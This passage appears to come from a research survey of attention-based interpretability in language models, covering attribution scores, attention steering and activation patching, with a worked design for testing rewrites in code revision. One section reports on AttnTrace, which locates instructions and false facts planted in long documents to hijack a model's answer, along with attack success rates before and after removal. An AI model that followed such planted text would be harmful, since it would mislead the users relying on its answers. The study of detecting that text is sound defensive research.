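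In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a report of a football game. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards that the answer mentions, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated text.

On new examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they deleted the five highest-scoring pieces, and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. AT2 beat both average attention and gradients on these tests. It roughly matched a method that runs at least 32 trial deletions on every new example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

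This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about the effects of deletions. But the method needed real deletions to identify the reliable heads, so nobody could have predicted those effects from the weights alone.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, had the more specific goal of finding text that someone has planted in a long document to manipulate a model's answer. They noticed that a passage's attention is often concentrated on a few tokens, such as full stops, so they averaged only the five highest weights in each passage. They also found that attention is divided among passages that support the same answer.

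Similar passages share attention because softmax weights must sum to 1. Suppose a planted passage has a score of 4, whose exponential is 54.6, and the exponentials for the rest of the text add up to 100. One such passage gets a weight of 0.353, while five get 0.146 each, or 0.73 in total. To counter this splitting, AttnTrace scores the passages in 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the document, and averages the results.

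The table shows precision, the share of the five passages picked by each method that contained planted text. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Planted false facts (HotpotQA) | Seconds per answer (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.33 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.27 | 192.1 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
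| TracLLM, a search with many trial deletions | 0.94 | 0.80 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 21.7 |

AT2 did worse than plain averaging on HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that different heads are useful for different tasks. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that coefficients learned on general examples worked about as well as task-specific ones.

Leave-one-out scored low because each document contained the planted text five times, so removing one copy often changed little. In the softmax example, removing a copy lowers the combined weight of the planted passages only from 0.73 to 0.69. Leave-one-out fails to find the planted text, but it correctly measures the small effect of deleting a single copy. Attention finds the text that supports the answer, but changing that text doesn't always alter the answer.

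Wang and colleagues also ran a deletion test on documents with three planted passages each. Removing the five highest-scoring passages reduced the success of a basic attack on MuSiQue from 77% to 1%. The method also worked for models whose weights aren't public. Using Llama's attention in place of GPT-5's, they cut the attack's success on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. Llama's attention can't have caused GPT-5's answers, so good predictions from attention weights don't show that attention causes the output.

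### Influence through the model's own answer

The measures so far follow influence from the prompt straight to the answer. In code revision, the model also reads what it has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add this indirect influence. They score how strongly each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. If the matrix $A$ holds these shares, the total influence over all paths is

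$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose 0.2 of the influence on a null check comes directly from line 2 of the prompt and 0.8 comes from a copy of line 2 that the model has just written. If half of the influence on that copy comes from line 2 of the prompt, line 2's total influence on the null check is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, three times its direct influence.

Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences from the prompt, starting with those ranked most influential, and tracked the probability of the original output. If the ranking is right, that probability should fall quickly. Adding the indirect paths improved the result in all 80 reported comparisons across five scoring methods, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third. The gains were largest for methods based on trial changes to the prompt. One of the five methods multiplied attention weights by integrated gradients.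 With indirect paths included, it did slightly worse than integrated gradients alone in seven of eight settings on one of the two measures, so the attention weights added little.

Gradients have also improved. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how a small change to token $t$ moves the model's final vector $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\mathsf{T}} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

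If $v$ is the vector for one output token, this is the ordinary gradient influence on that token's logit. They also used the direction that most changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. To test the methods, they replaced the embeddings of the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and scored the fall in the correct token's log-probability. For LLaMA-3.2-3B on passages with a missing last word, the scores were −0.23 for random tokens, −1.12 for the best older gradient method and −1.17 for the new direction, where lower is better. Their new methods did clearly better in 10 of 12 settings, but they didn't compare them with attention. The first tokens of a text also sometimes had high scores, which they attribute to the attention sink. Gradients therefore don't avoid that problem entirely.

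It is hard to say whether attention or gradients better predict the effects of deletions in general. Gradients did badly in AttnTrace's documents of over 10,000 words and well in these much shorter passages. They predicted better than attention in Serrano and Smith's study and worse in Cohen-Wang and colleagues', but the two studies used different gradients. Serrano and Smith took derivatives with respect to the attention weights, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues took them with respect to the tokens.

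A method that predicts the effects of deletions perfectly could still fail to predict the effects of harmless rewrites. Deleting `repo.save(profile);` would leave nothing for a null check to protect, so every good method should give that line a high score. Rewriting it as `this.repo.save(profile);` keeps the same information and might change nothing in the answer except that line. Renaming `start` could cause a copying error, even though deleting the whole timer might not affect the null check.

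### Attention in code models

Length-based correction also helps with code. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, examined CodeBERT, an encoder trained on programs and their descriptions. In both Java and Python, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched the code's syntactic structure better than the attention weights did. A study of local attention in code that uses only the weights could therefore miss structure the model has learned. But a measure can match a program's syntax without predicting which rewrite will break a revision.

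For *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 25 developers in 92 sessions of answering questions about code. They derived a measure from the attention weights of the model CodeGen that predicted the next line a developer would look at with 47% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for predictions based on other developers' sessions. The weights evidently reflect some of the connections that people follow when they read code.

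Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much less agreement in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?* They compared the words programmers considered important in a task description with the words that mattered to six models, including GPT-4, and the two sets consistently differed.

In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, agreement with programmers makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful. A developer may look at line 2 to understand line 3, while the model's output depends on the spelling of a variable the developer barely notices. When Kou and colleagues asked programmers which account of a model's attention they preferred, the programmers often chose one made by changing words in the prompt and observing the effect on the output, without using attention weights.

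## Does redirecting attention change what the model does?

Redirecting attention to a short piece of text that contains what the model needs can change the output a great deal. Raising attention to a whole class of common words has had little effect. Even when redirecting attention fixes an error, that doesn't show that misplaced attention caused it, because extra attention can make up for other problems.

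### Changing the weights

Researchers usually redirect attention by adding a bias $B$ to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax, which multiplies the exponentials of those scores by $e^B$. If the chosen tokens had a combined weight of $p$, their new weight is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{B}}{1 - p + p\,e^{B}}$$

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a bias of 1 on the third token raises its weight from 0.090 to 0.212.

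*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced post-hoc attention steering (PASTA), which changes the attention weights in selected heads after the softmax. It multiplies the weight of every token outside the marked text by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This has the same effect as adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the marked tokens' scores before the softmax. It would raise the third token's weight from 0.090 to 0.908.

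A fixed bias is the same however much attention the text already gets. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, instead set a target share of attention, $\psi$, for the marked tokens. Their method, SpotLight, adds $\ln(\psi/p)$ to those tokens' scores where their current share $p$ is below the target. With a target of 0.2, the third token's weight would rise to 0.180.

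All three methods act through the score pathway and don't change the values in the layer they modify. Later layers then receive different inputs, so their values can change.

### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya tested whether function words help small models use text up to about 100 tokens back. They counted articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks as function words.

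The first experiment replaced one kind of function word with line breaks over a stretch of text leading up to a target word and, for comparison, replaced the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered the target word's probability more than replacing content words did at 16 of 21 distances. At 50 tokens, the drops were 0.094 for prepositions and 0.063 for content words. Replacing prepositions had the larger effect at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The average effect varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

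If function words matter, giving them more attention might help. The researchers added a bias of between 0.1 and 2 to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers.

| Model | Random seeds | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | 5.0 points worse |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 2.8 points better at 15 tokens, 1.5 points worse at 40 |

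In OPT, the gains at short distances and the losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya checked that the strongest bias had moved attention. Mean attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They didn't check this at greater distances, where the bias may have moved less attention.

Even the rise at five tokens is surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies each exponential by 7.4, so a 16% rise in a single head would mean that function words already had about 84% of the weight. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, is also the study's average for all tokens five positions back. The check may have covered every token at that distance, in which case it doesn't show how much the function words gained.

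It is also unclear what the points in the table measure. The paper presents them as changes in "degradation", but its only formula for that term describes the decline in attention weights, not in the quality of predictions.

### Commas and retrieval

Inserting commas had a clearer effect than the bias. The researchers put commas between neighbouring content words, as a rough stand-in for clause boundaries, and compared this with inserting random content words at random places. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, both insertions lowered the target word's probability, but the commas lowered it by only 0.007, compared with 0.029 for the random words.

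Redirecting attention improved the prediction in LLaMA-3.2-3B. At 50 tokens, the target word rose by an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 for random words. But a word that can rise that far was probably never close to being the model's choice.

Dangal and Shakya suggest that a comma adds a new position where the model can gather information, whereas a bias only increases attention to existing positions. That is plausible, but the bias acted in every layer, so it should also have changed what the existing positions contained.

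The last experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieval. Each prompt contained four similar facts with made-up names. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Decline in attention by 80 tokens | Success at 10 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
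| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

The researchers conclude that the decline in attention doesn't predict retrieval, and they cite OPT's lead over LLaMA as their best evidence. But OPT's attention declines more slowly, so we would expect it to lead if the decline did matter. Better evidence is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although average attention was far lower at 80. Even this is uncertain, because the longer distance also spread the facts further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

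All the models in these experiments are small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. The results give reason to doubt that more attention to function words helps, but they are weak evidence about attention in general.

### Marking the text that matters

Zhang and colleagues marked a sentence they knew to be important, such as the instruction or the fact that answers the question. To choose which attention heads to steer, they steered each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that ranked highly on several tasks. The table shows the percentage of successes for LLaMA-7B.

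| Task | Marked text | No steering | Heads chosen on other tasks | Heads chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a data format | Instruction | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Change "he" and "she" to "they" | Instruction | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Name a person's occupation | First sentence of a biography | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Prefer a new fact to an old one | New fact | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

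Steering also made LLaMA less sensitive to wording. Across three equivalent wordings of the JSON instruction, the model produced valid JSON in 36% to 60% of cases without steering and 87% to 97% with it. However, the rewording was in the marked text itself, not near it.

Strong steering can make a model follow an instruction at the expense of the task. With steering, GPT-J, the other model in the study, produced valid JSON in 91.5% of cases, up from 28.8%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head in LLaMA, it did worse on the JSON task than with no steering.

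SpotLight steers every head, with a target share of only 10% of attention. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested it on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as a minimum length, the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points with SpotLight. PASTA changed it by −3 to +3 points. On HotpotQA, where they marked the facts needed to answer each question, SpotLight raised exact match by 2 to 6 points. Steering a single head or layer gave erratic results and often made performance worse.

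In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) also steered every head, but with a constant bias on the instruction. They tuned its strength on separate examples, up to a multiplier of 20 (a bias of about 3). In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, success at adopting a persona rose from 86.0% to 92.5%, and at expressing a given emotion from 69.3% to 88.0%. Question answering stayed at 62.5%, while PASTA and SpotLight lowered it to 56.0% and 58.0%.

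They also showed that the instruction can get too much attention. With SpotLight's target set to 40%, a model told to answer "How do you define art?" in a sad tone described its sadness and ignored the question. Steering strength may therefore explain why steering every head failed with PASTA's large bias but worked with these gentler ones.

### Steering attention in rewritten code

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) come closest to testing attention on semantics-preserving changes to code in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*. They rewrote Java programs by renaming identifiers, adding dead code, rearranging the control flow or routing calls through extra methods. Four models had to judge whether statements about the results were true.

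Their method, CodeSteer, first analyses the program to find code that both depends on the input and affects the output. It gives each token a relevance $r_j$, and then changes the attention weights to

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(r_j + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(r_k + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. It does this only in later layers, in the quarter or so of heads that already attend most to the relevant code. Rong and colleagues compared it with a prompt that told the model to concentrate on the same tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HumanEval-X, a set of short programming problems.

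| Model | Original code | Rewritten code | Rewritten, with prompt | Rewritten, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.6 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.3 | 80.2 | 68.0 | 87.3 |

Steering recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in every model, and between 28% and 81% on a second set of problems. The prompt was less reliable and sometimes made results worse, much like the attempts to emphasise the tagged code in code revision.

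Renaming did the most damage to Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval-X, lowering its score from 76.5% to 40.2%, and steering raised it to 78.3%. Guessing between true and false would be expected to score 50%, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer after renaming. Part of the recovery could therefore come from producing an answer at all.

CodeSteer acts only while the model writes and doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. Since it improves answers without changing the vectors at the rewritten code, those vectors must already have contained enough information for a better answer. This is evidence, at least in this task, against the idea that harmless rewrites worsen answers only by corrupting those vectors through mixing in early layers.

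### Amplifying the prompt without changing attention

Tian and Zhang (2024) describe a similar problem in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. In five code models, they found that the share of attention on the prompt fell as the model wrote more code. Incorrect solutions were also longer than correct ones at the same level of difficulty.

Their remedy doesn't change attention. It runs the model twice, with and without the chosen part of the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the logits:

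$$f_{\text{new}} = f_{\text{masked}} + \omega\,(f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{masked}})$$

If a token's logit is 3 with the full prompt and 2 with the chosen text masked, a strength $\omega$ of 1.25 raises it to 3.25. The difference between the first two logits is a blank-out score, so the method directly increases the output's sensitivity to the chosen text, however that text affects it.

They tested it on six models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, and tuned the strength on a fifth of the tasks at a time. The largest gain was on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went from solving 75.6% of problems to 88.5%. Gains averaged 7.4 points on HumanEval and under two points on two harder benchmarks.

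The main results come from applying anchoring only when the model's first solution fails a test. This protects solutions that were already right and gives the model a second attempt at the rest. Without test cases, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of anchoring itself.

Anchoring improved results by an average of 11.7 points on long prompts and 1.1 points on short ones. Tian and Zhang take this as evidence that anchoring counteracts the loss of attention. But the models also had more room to improve on long prompts, where they solved 31% of the problems without anchoring, compared with 74% on short ones.

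Choosing a narrower part of the prompt didn't always help. Anchoring the whole task description raised the HumanEval score by 5.5 points, while anchoring only the words that programmers had marked as important raised it by 3.7. Tian and Zhang suggest that the model needs different words at different steps, and that seemingly unimportant tokens such as separators also carry useful signals.

### Why the results differ

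The successful methods mostly direct attention to better-chosen text. For example, a researcher who marks the new fact in "Previously X, currently Y" has already identified the answer the model should give. Dangal and Shakya, by contrast, raised attention to every "of" and comma, whether or not it was relevant to the prediction.

A bias also has less effect on each token when it applies to many tokens. If function words already have 40% of a head's weight, a bias of 2 raises their share to 83%, which roughly doubles the weight of each one. If a sentence has 1% of the weight, the same bias raises the sentence's share to 6.9%, nearly seven times as much.

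Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*. Their method raises attention to marked tokens by editing their keys. They gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Steering towards the middle passages made the models much better at finding answers there, but steering towards all 30 slightly worsened the usual drop in accuracy for answers in the middle.

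The choice of heads can matter just as much. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, played recordings of six speakers to audio language models and asked about one of them. Biasing 100 of Ultravox's 1,024 heads, picked because their attention to the audio moved with the question, made the model describe the chosen speaker in 99.0% of trials. Biasing another 100, picked for how much attention they gave the speaker asked about, worked in only 1.7%. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports similar control over which part of an image a model describes, also with 100 heads.

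Comparisons with random heads need several random sets. Five random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox had success rates from under 1% to 65%, so a comparison with only one set could have made the same method look either specific or useless.

Some tasks depend much less than others on which heads are edited. When Li and colleagues edited the keys in random directions and in every head, Qwen3-4B's preference for the new fact still rose from 45% to 86%, but its score for changing every pronoun fell from 91% to 37%.

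More attention can also help only if the marked text's vectors contain something useful. In the null-check example, the review comment comes after the code, so the causal mask keeps the comment out of the vectors at line 3. Steering attention towards line 3 might help the model copy that line, but it wouldn't supply the reviewer's request. Similarly, Tian and Zhang note that anchoring does little for a model that lacks the ability to solve the problem.

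### Does a successful fix reveal the cause?

A successful redirection shows that attention to the marked text in the steered heads can affect the output. If the steering starts only after the model has processed the prompt, it also shows that the prompt's vectors contain usable information. Neither result establishes whether the model originally failed because it gave that text too little attention.

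Prompt anchoring fixes wrong programs by changing the logits without changing the attention weights, which shows that a method can compensate for an error without reversing its cause. Steering attention could do the same. For example, a model might miscopy a line because an odd name nearby altered the information its attention heads took from the prompt. Extra attention to the correct line could outweigh that interference even if attention to that line had never fallen.

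The steering may also change more than researchers intend. In Ultravox, at the strength where steering reached its full effect, Das found that only 17% of the attention the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. About 42% came from the text of the prompt and 41% from the attention sink, so the bias did more than correct a wrong choice between speakers.

In CodeSteer, the steered models wrote longer reasoning before they answered, which could account for some of the improvement. The recovery figures also compare steered models on rewritten programs with unsteered models on the originals. If steering helps as much on the originals, it makes the models better at the task generally without removing the effect of the rewrites.

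A failed redirection is also inconclusive, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong attention heads, text or steering strength. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) partly guards against this by first cutting attention between tests and code to predict where steering would work. The predictions held in the Qwen models, but the first trial used only five prompts.

None of these studies varied the distance between a harmless change and the marked text, so they don't test the proximity effect. If nearby rewrites cause more failures because they draw attention away from the reviewed code, attention to that code should fall further after a nearby rewrite than after a distant one. Restoring only the lost attention should then remove the difference in failure rates. A large boost in attention that helped equally after both kinds of rewrite would be a useful repair, but it wouldn't explain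 the proximity effect.

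## How can one test whether attention carries the effect of a change?

The most direct test is to change the input, restore the attention weights from the original input, and measure how much of the effect disappears. In such experiments, changes in attention weights have explained most of the effect in one task and very little in another, so we can't assume either result for code revision. To test the proximity effect, researchers would also have to compare nearby changes with distant ones.

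### Switching off heads and links

Head ablation switches off an attention head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Using the average is less likely to put the model into a state it doesn't normally reach, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer without feed-forward parts to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. Switching off 4, 6 or all 8 attention heads in a single layer hardly changed the model's accuracy on average across the layers they tried. Since only attention moves information between positions, the heads in the other layers must have moved enough to maintain that accuracy, although one layer could have mattered more without changing the average much.

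Attention knockout sets the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so no information can pass directly between them in that layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

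A knockout needs a control, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, and any such change might harm the output. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of link in the same layers as a control. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, repeats each blocking experiment on random heads or on a neighbouring token. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares the link of interest with a control link and uses 100 repeats to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance.

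Ablation and knockout remove both the attention weights and the content that the heads read, so neither method can show which of the two a rename altered.

### Copying states between runs

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another, as Abdelsalam and colleagues did to follow a misleading name or comment through a code model. If $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, the recovery score is

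$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}$$

As before, a score of 1 means full recovery.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how reliable activation patching is. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the answer to "John". They then restored the original outputs of a few attention heads that control which name later heads copy, and the model's preference for "Mary" recovered completely, with a score of 1.04.

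When they instead corrupted the second "John" by adding random noise to its embedding, the same repair scored only 0.49. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the answer placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With the noise, these heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise put the model into a state unlike any that arose in training, so that restoring a few heads was no longer enough. Renaming a variable to another ordinary name should largely avoid this.

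The choice of metric also affects which heads patching finds. Two heads in GPT-2 are known to reduce the model's preference for the right name, but patching found only one of them when Zhang and Nanda measured the name's probability. The change had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and patching found both heads when they measured it instead.

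The logit difference has the opposite problem because it has no upper limit. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that scores far above 1 can hide scores below 1 in an average. Relative measures can also mislead. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in log-probability by its starting value, so a drop of 0.2 counts as 100% if the starting value was −0.2 but 10% if it was −2.0.

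Path patching limits the copy to one route through the network. For instance, researchers can hold the attention weights fixed to separate routes through the weights from routes through the values (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026).

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B multiple-choice questions that it normally answered correctly, and added a persuasive passage that made it choose a wrong option. Restoring the full original output of one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the right option by 47.28 percentage points. Restoring only the head's attention weights, and leaving its values as they were, raised it by 42.10 points, 89% as much. This head copies whichever option it attends to, so the passage could change the answer by redirecting the head's attention.

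### When other heads compensate

If two heads do the same job, switching off only one may barely change the output, even if switching off both would ruin it. Heads can also change their behaviour in response to an intervention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from repeating a name. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had compensated for the altered ones by attending to the name themselves.

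The effects of patching individual heads don't simply add up either. In Busigin and Pinter's experiment with split words, patching one head closed 17% of the gap and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. Arora and colleagues conclude that a complete account would require testing every combination of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ runs.

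Testing heads one at a time can therefore miss the cause of the proximity effect. It is safer to restore the weights of all heads together first and then narrow the search.

### Why did the head attend there?

Even if altered weights turn out to be the cause, we would still want to know why they changed. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions, and each vector is a sum of parts. So the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of parts:

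$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} c_{mi}^{\mathsf T}\, W_{QK}\, c_{nj}$$

Here $c_{mi}$ is part $m$ of the vector at position $i$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues use parts that correspond to recognisable concepts. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to the first "Sally" partly because its vector contains a part that stands for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this part from those heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

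This explains a token's score but not its weight, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for this competition with a method called ACC++. It removes the most influential parts one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then repeats the procedure on whatever produced those parts. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average trace in Gemma-2 2B had 215 links, down from 7,086 with the previous version of the method.

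They also found that the route depends on the wording. In GPT-2 it varied with the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M with smaller changes in phrasing. A rewrite may therefore change which heads produce the answer even when the answer stays the same. When a rename disturbs the output, ACC++ could show which part of the new name's vector attracted attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method for finding such parts without training an extra model.

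### Splitting the effect

Three runs are enough for a first estimate of how much of an effect comes from altered weights. Suppose a rename lowers the model's preference for the right token, measured as a logit difference. These figures are invented:

- On the original input, the preference is 4.0.
- On the changed input, it is 1.0.
- On the changed input with the original attention weights restored, it is 3.0.

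The rename causes a loss of 3.0, and restoring the attention weights recovers 2.0 of that, so altered weights account for two thirds of the loss. The remaining third comes from altered content, which reaches the output through the values.

To do this, researchers record every head's attention weights in the first run and reuse them in the third, while the model recomputes its values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used the same technique to study ablation, removing a head but keeping all attention weights as they were before, so that the removal could affect later heads only through their values.

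The reverse substitution, which puts the changed weights into the original run, may give a different share. In a simple example, a single head reads two tokens and its output is the preference. The first token is in the line the model should revise and has a value of 5. The second token is the variable name, and the rename changes that token's value from 0 to −5 and raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.4.

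| Weights | Values | Calculation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 | 4.0 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) | 1.0 |
| Original | Changed | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) | 3.0 |
| Changed | Original | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 | 3.0 |

Putting the changed weights into the original run lowers the preference only from 4.0 to 3.0, which is one third of the loss. The two methods give different results because extra attention to the name lowers the preference more when the values at the name have also changed. Changing only the values also lowers the preference by 1.0, but changing both lowers it by 3.0, so 1.0 of the loss appears only when both change. The first method includes this shared part in the effect of the weights and the second leaves it out, so researchers should report both results.

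The direction of copying can matter a great deal in real models. Sun and colleagues copied the outputs of eight attention heads between persuasive prompts and versions of those prompts without the wrong option's name. In Gemma-3-12B, copying in one direction closed 12% of the gap between the two prompts, and copying in the other closed 63%.

### Weights in one task, values in another

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, also tested attention's weights and values separately, but got almost the opposite result from Sun and colleagues. They gave models instructions, such as rules for vegan cooking, and a passage that either supported or partly contradicted them. Near the start of the answer, they replaced attention's contribution in the conflicting run with its contribution from the supportive run. They then repeated this, replacing only the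 weights or only the values.

Across four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, replacing only the values recovered 65% to 83% of the full effect, and replacing only the attention weights recovered 8.5% to 15%. In Llama-3-8B, the shares were 68.3% and 15.1%, and recovering the remaining 16.6% required replacing both.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues. In the persuasion test, the four options stay the same, and the model only has to pick one. In the test of conflicting instructions, the content of the passage itself changes, so the values at its tokens are bound to change. Sun and colleagues also reported the result for one head selected for its large effect, whereas Jiang and colleagues included all the heads in a layer.

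The gain in actual answers was also small. The same approach raised Llama-3-8B's share of valid answers by only 5.94 percentage points, although the share had been 72.1% with supportive passages and 13.9% with conflicting ones. Most of what made the answers invalid must have acted elsewhere or at other steps.

A rename in code could resemble either task. Like the persuasion test, it leaves nearly all the tokens unchanged, but it also changes the content of some tokens that the model may have to copy.

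### A design for the proximity effect

Suppose a decoder model receives this method:

```
 1  void sync(User user, Order order) {
 2      int m = log.size();
 3      users.save(user);
 4      log.trim(m);
 5      cache.clear();
 6      queue.flush();
 7      int n = log.size();
 8      orders.save(order);
 9      log.trim(n);
10  }
```

A reviewer requests a null check on `user` before line 3 in one comment and on `order` before line 8 in another. The variable `m` is renamed to `k` in one rewrite, and `n` is renamed to `k` in another. Neither `m` nor `n` matters for either fix.

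Researchers would test both renames with both comments. Renaming `m` is a nearby change when the comment is about line 3 and a distant one when it is about line 8, and the reverse holds for `n`. Only the referenced region changes, not the code, so any general difference between the two variables cancels out. The design also separates nearness to the referenced region from nearness to the end of the prompt, because `n` is always closer to the end.

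The two renames are the same type and size of change. They also keep the number of tokens constant if the tokenizer treats each name as one token. The number must stay constant because a head's weights form a list with one entry per token. If a rename adds a token, the original list has no entry for it, and every later entry belongs to a different position. For this reason, Garg and Beck had to exclude deleted words and inserted sentences from their patching experiments with language models.

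It also means the test can't cover most of the rewrites in the code-revision study, because dead code, try–catch wrappers and extra variables all add tokens. Even if altered attention weights explained the effect of renames, they might not explain the effect of these larger rewrites.

The score should cover only the tokens to be revised, so that copying errors elsewhere don't count. For the comment on line 3, the model should write `if` where the original has `users`, so the score is the logit of `if` minus the logit of `users`. To score later tokens of the fix, researchers can supply the correct text up to that point.

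A continuous score is also more sensitive than a count of successes. In the code-revision study, the effect of distance was small, a rise in success from 78% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise by counting successes, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,500 independent results at each distance.

In the first test, the model should write only the revised lines, so that a new copy of line 2 can't interfere with the fix. Repeating the test with the model writing the whole method would show how much this copy adds.

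With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Rename | Original | Changed | Changed, with original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the referenced line | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Far from it | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

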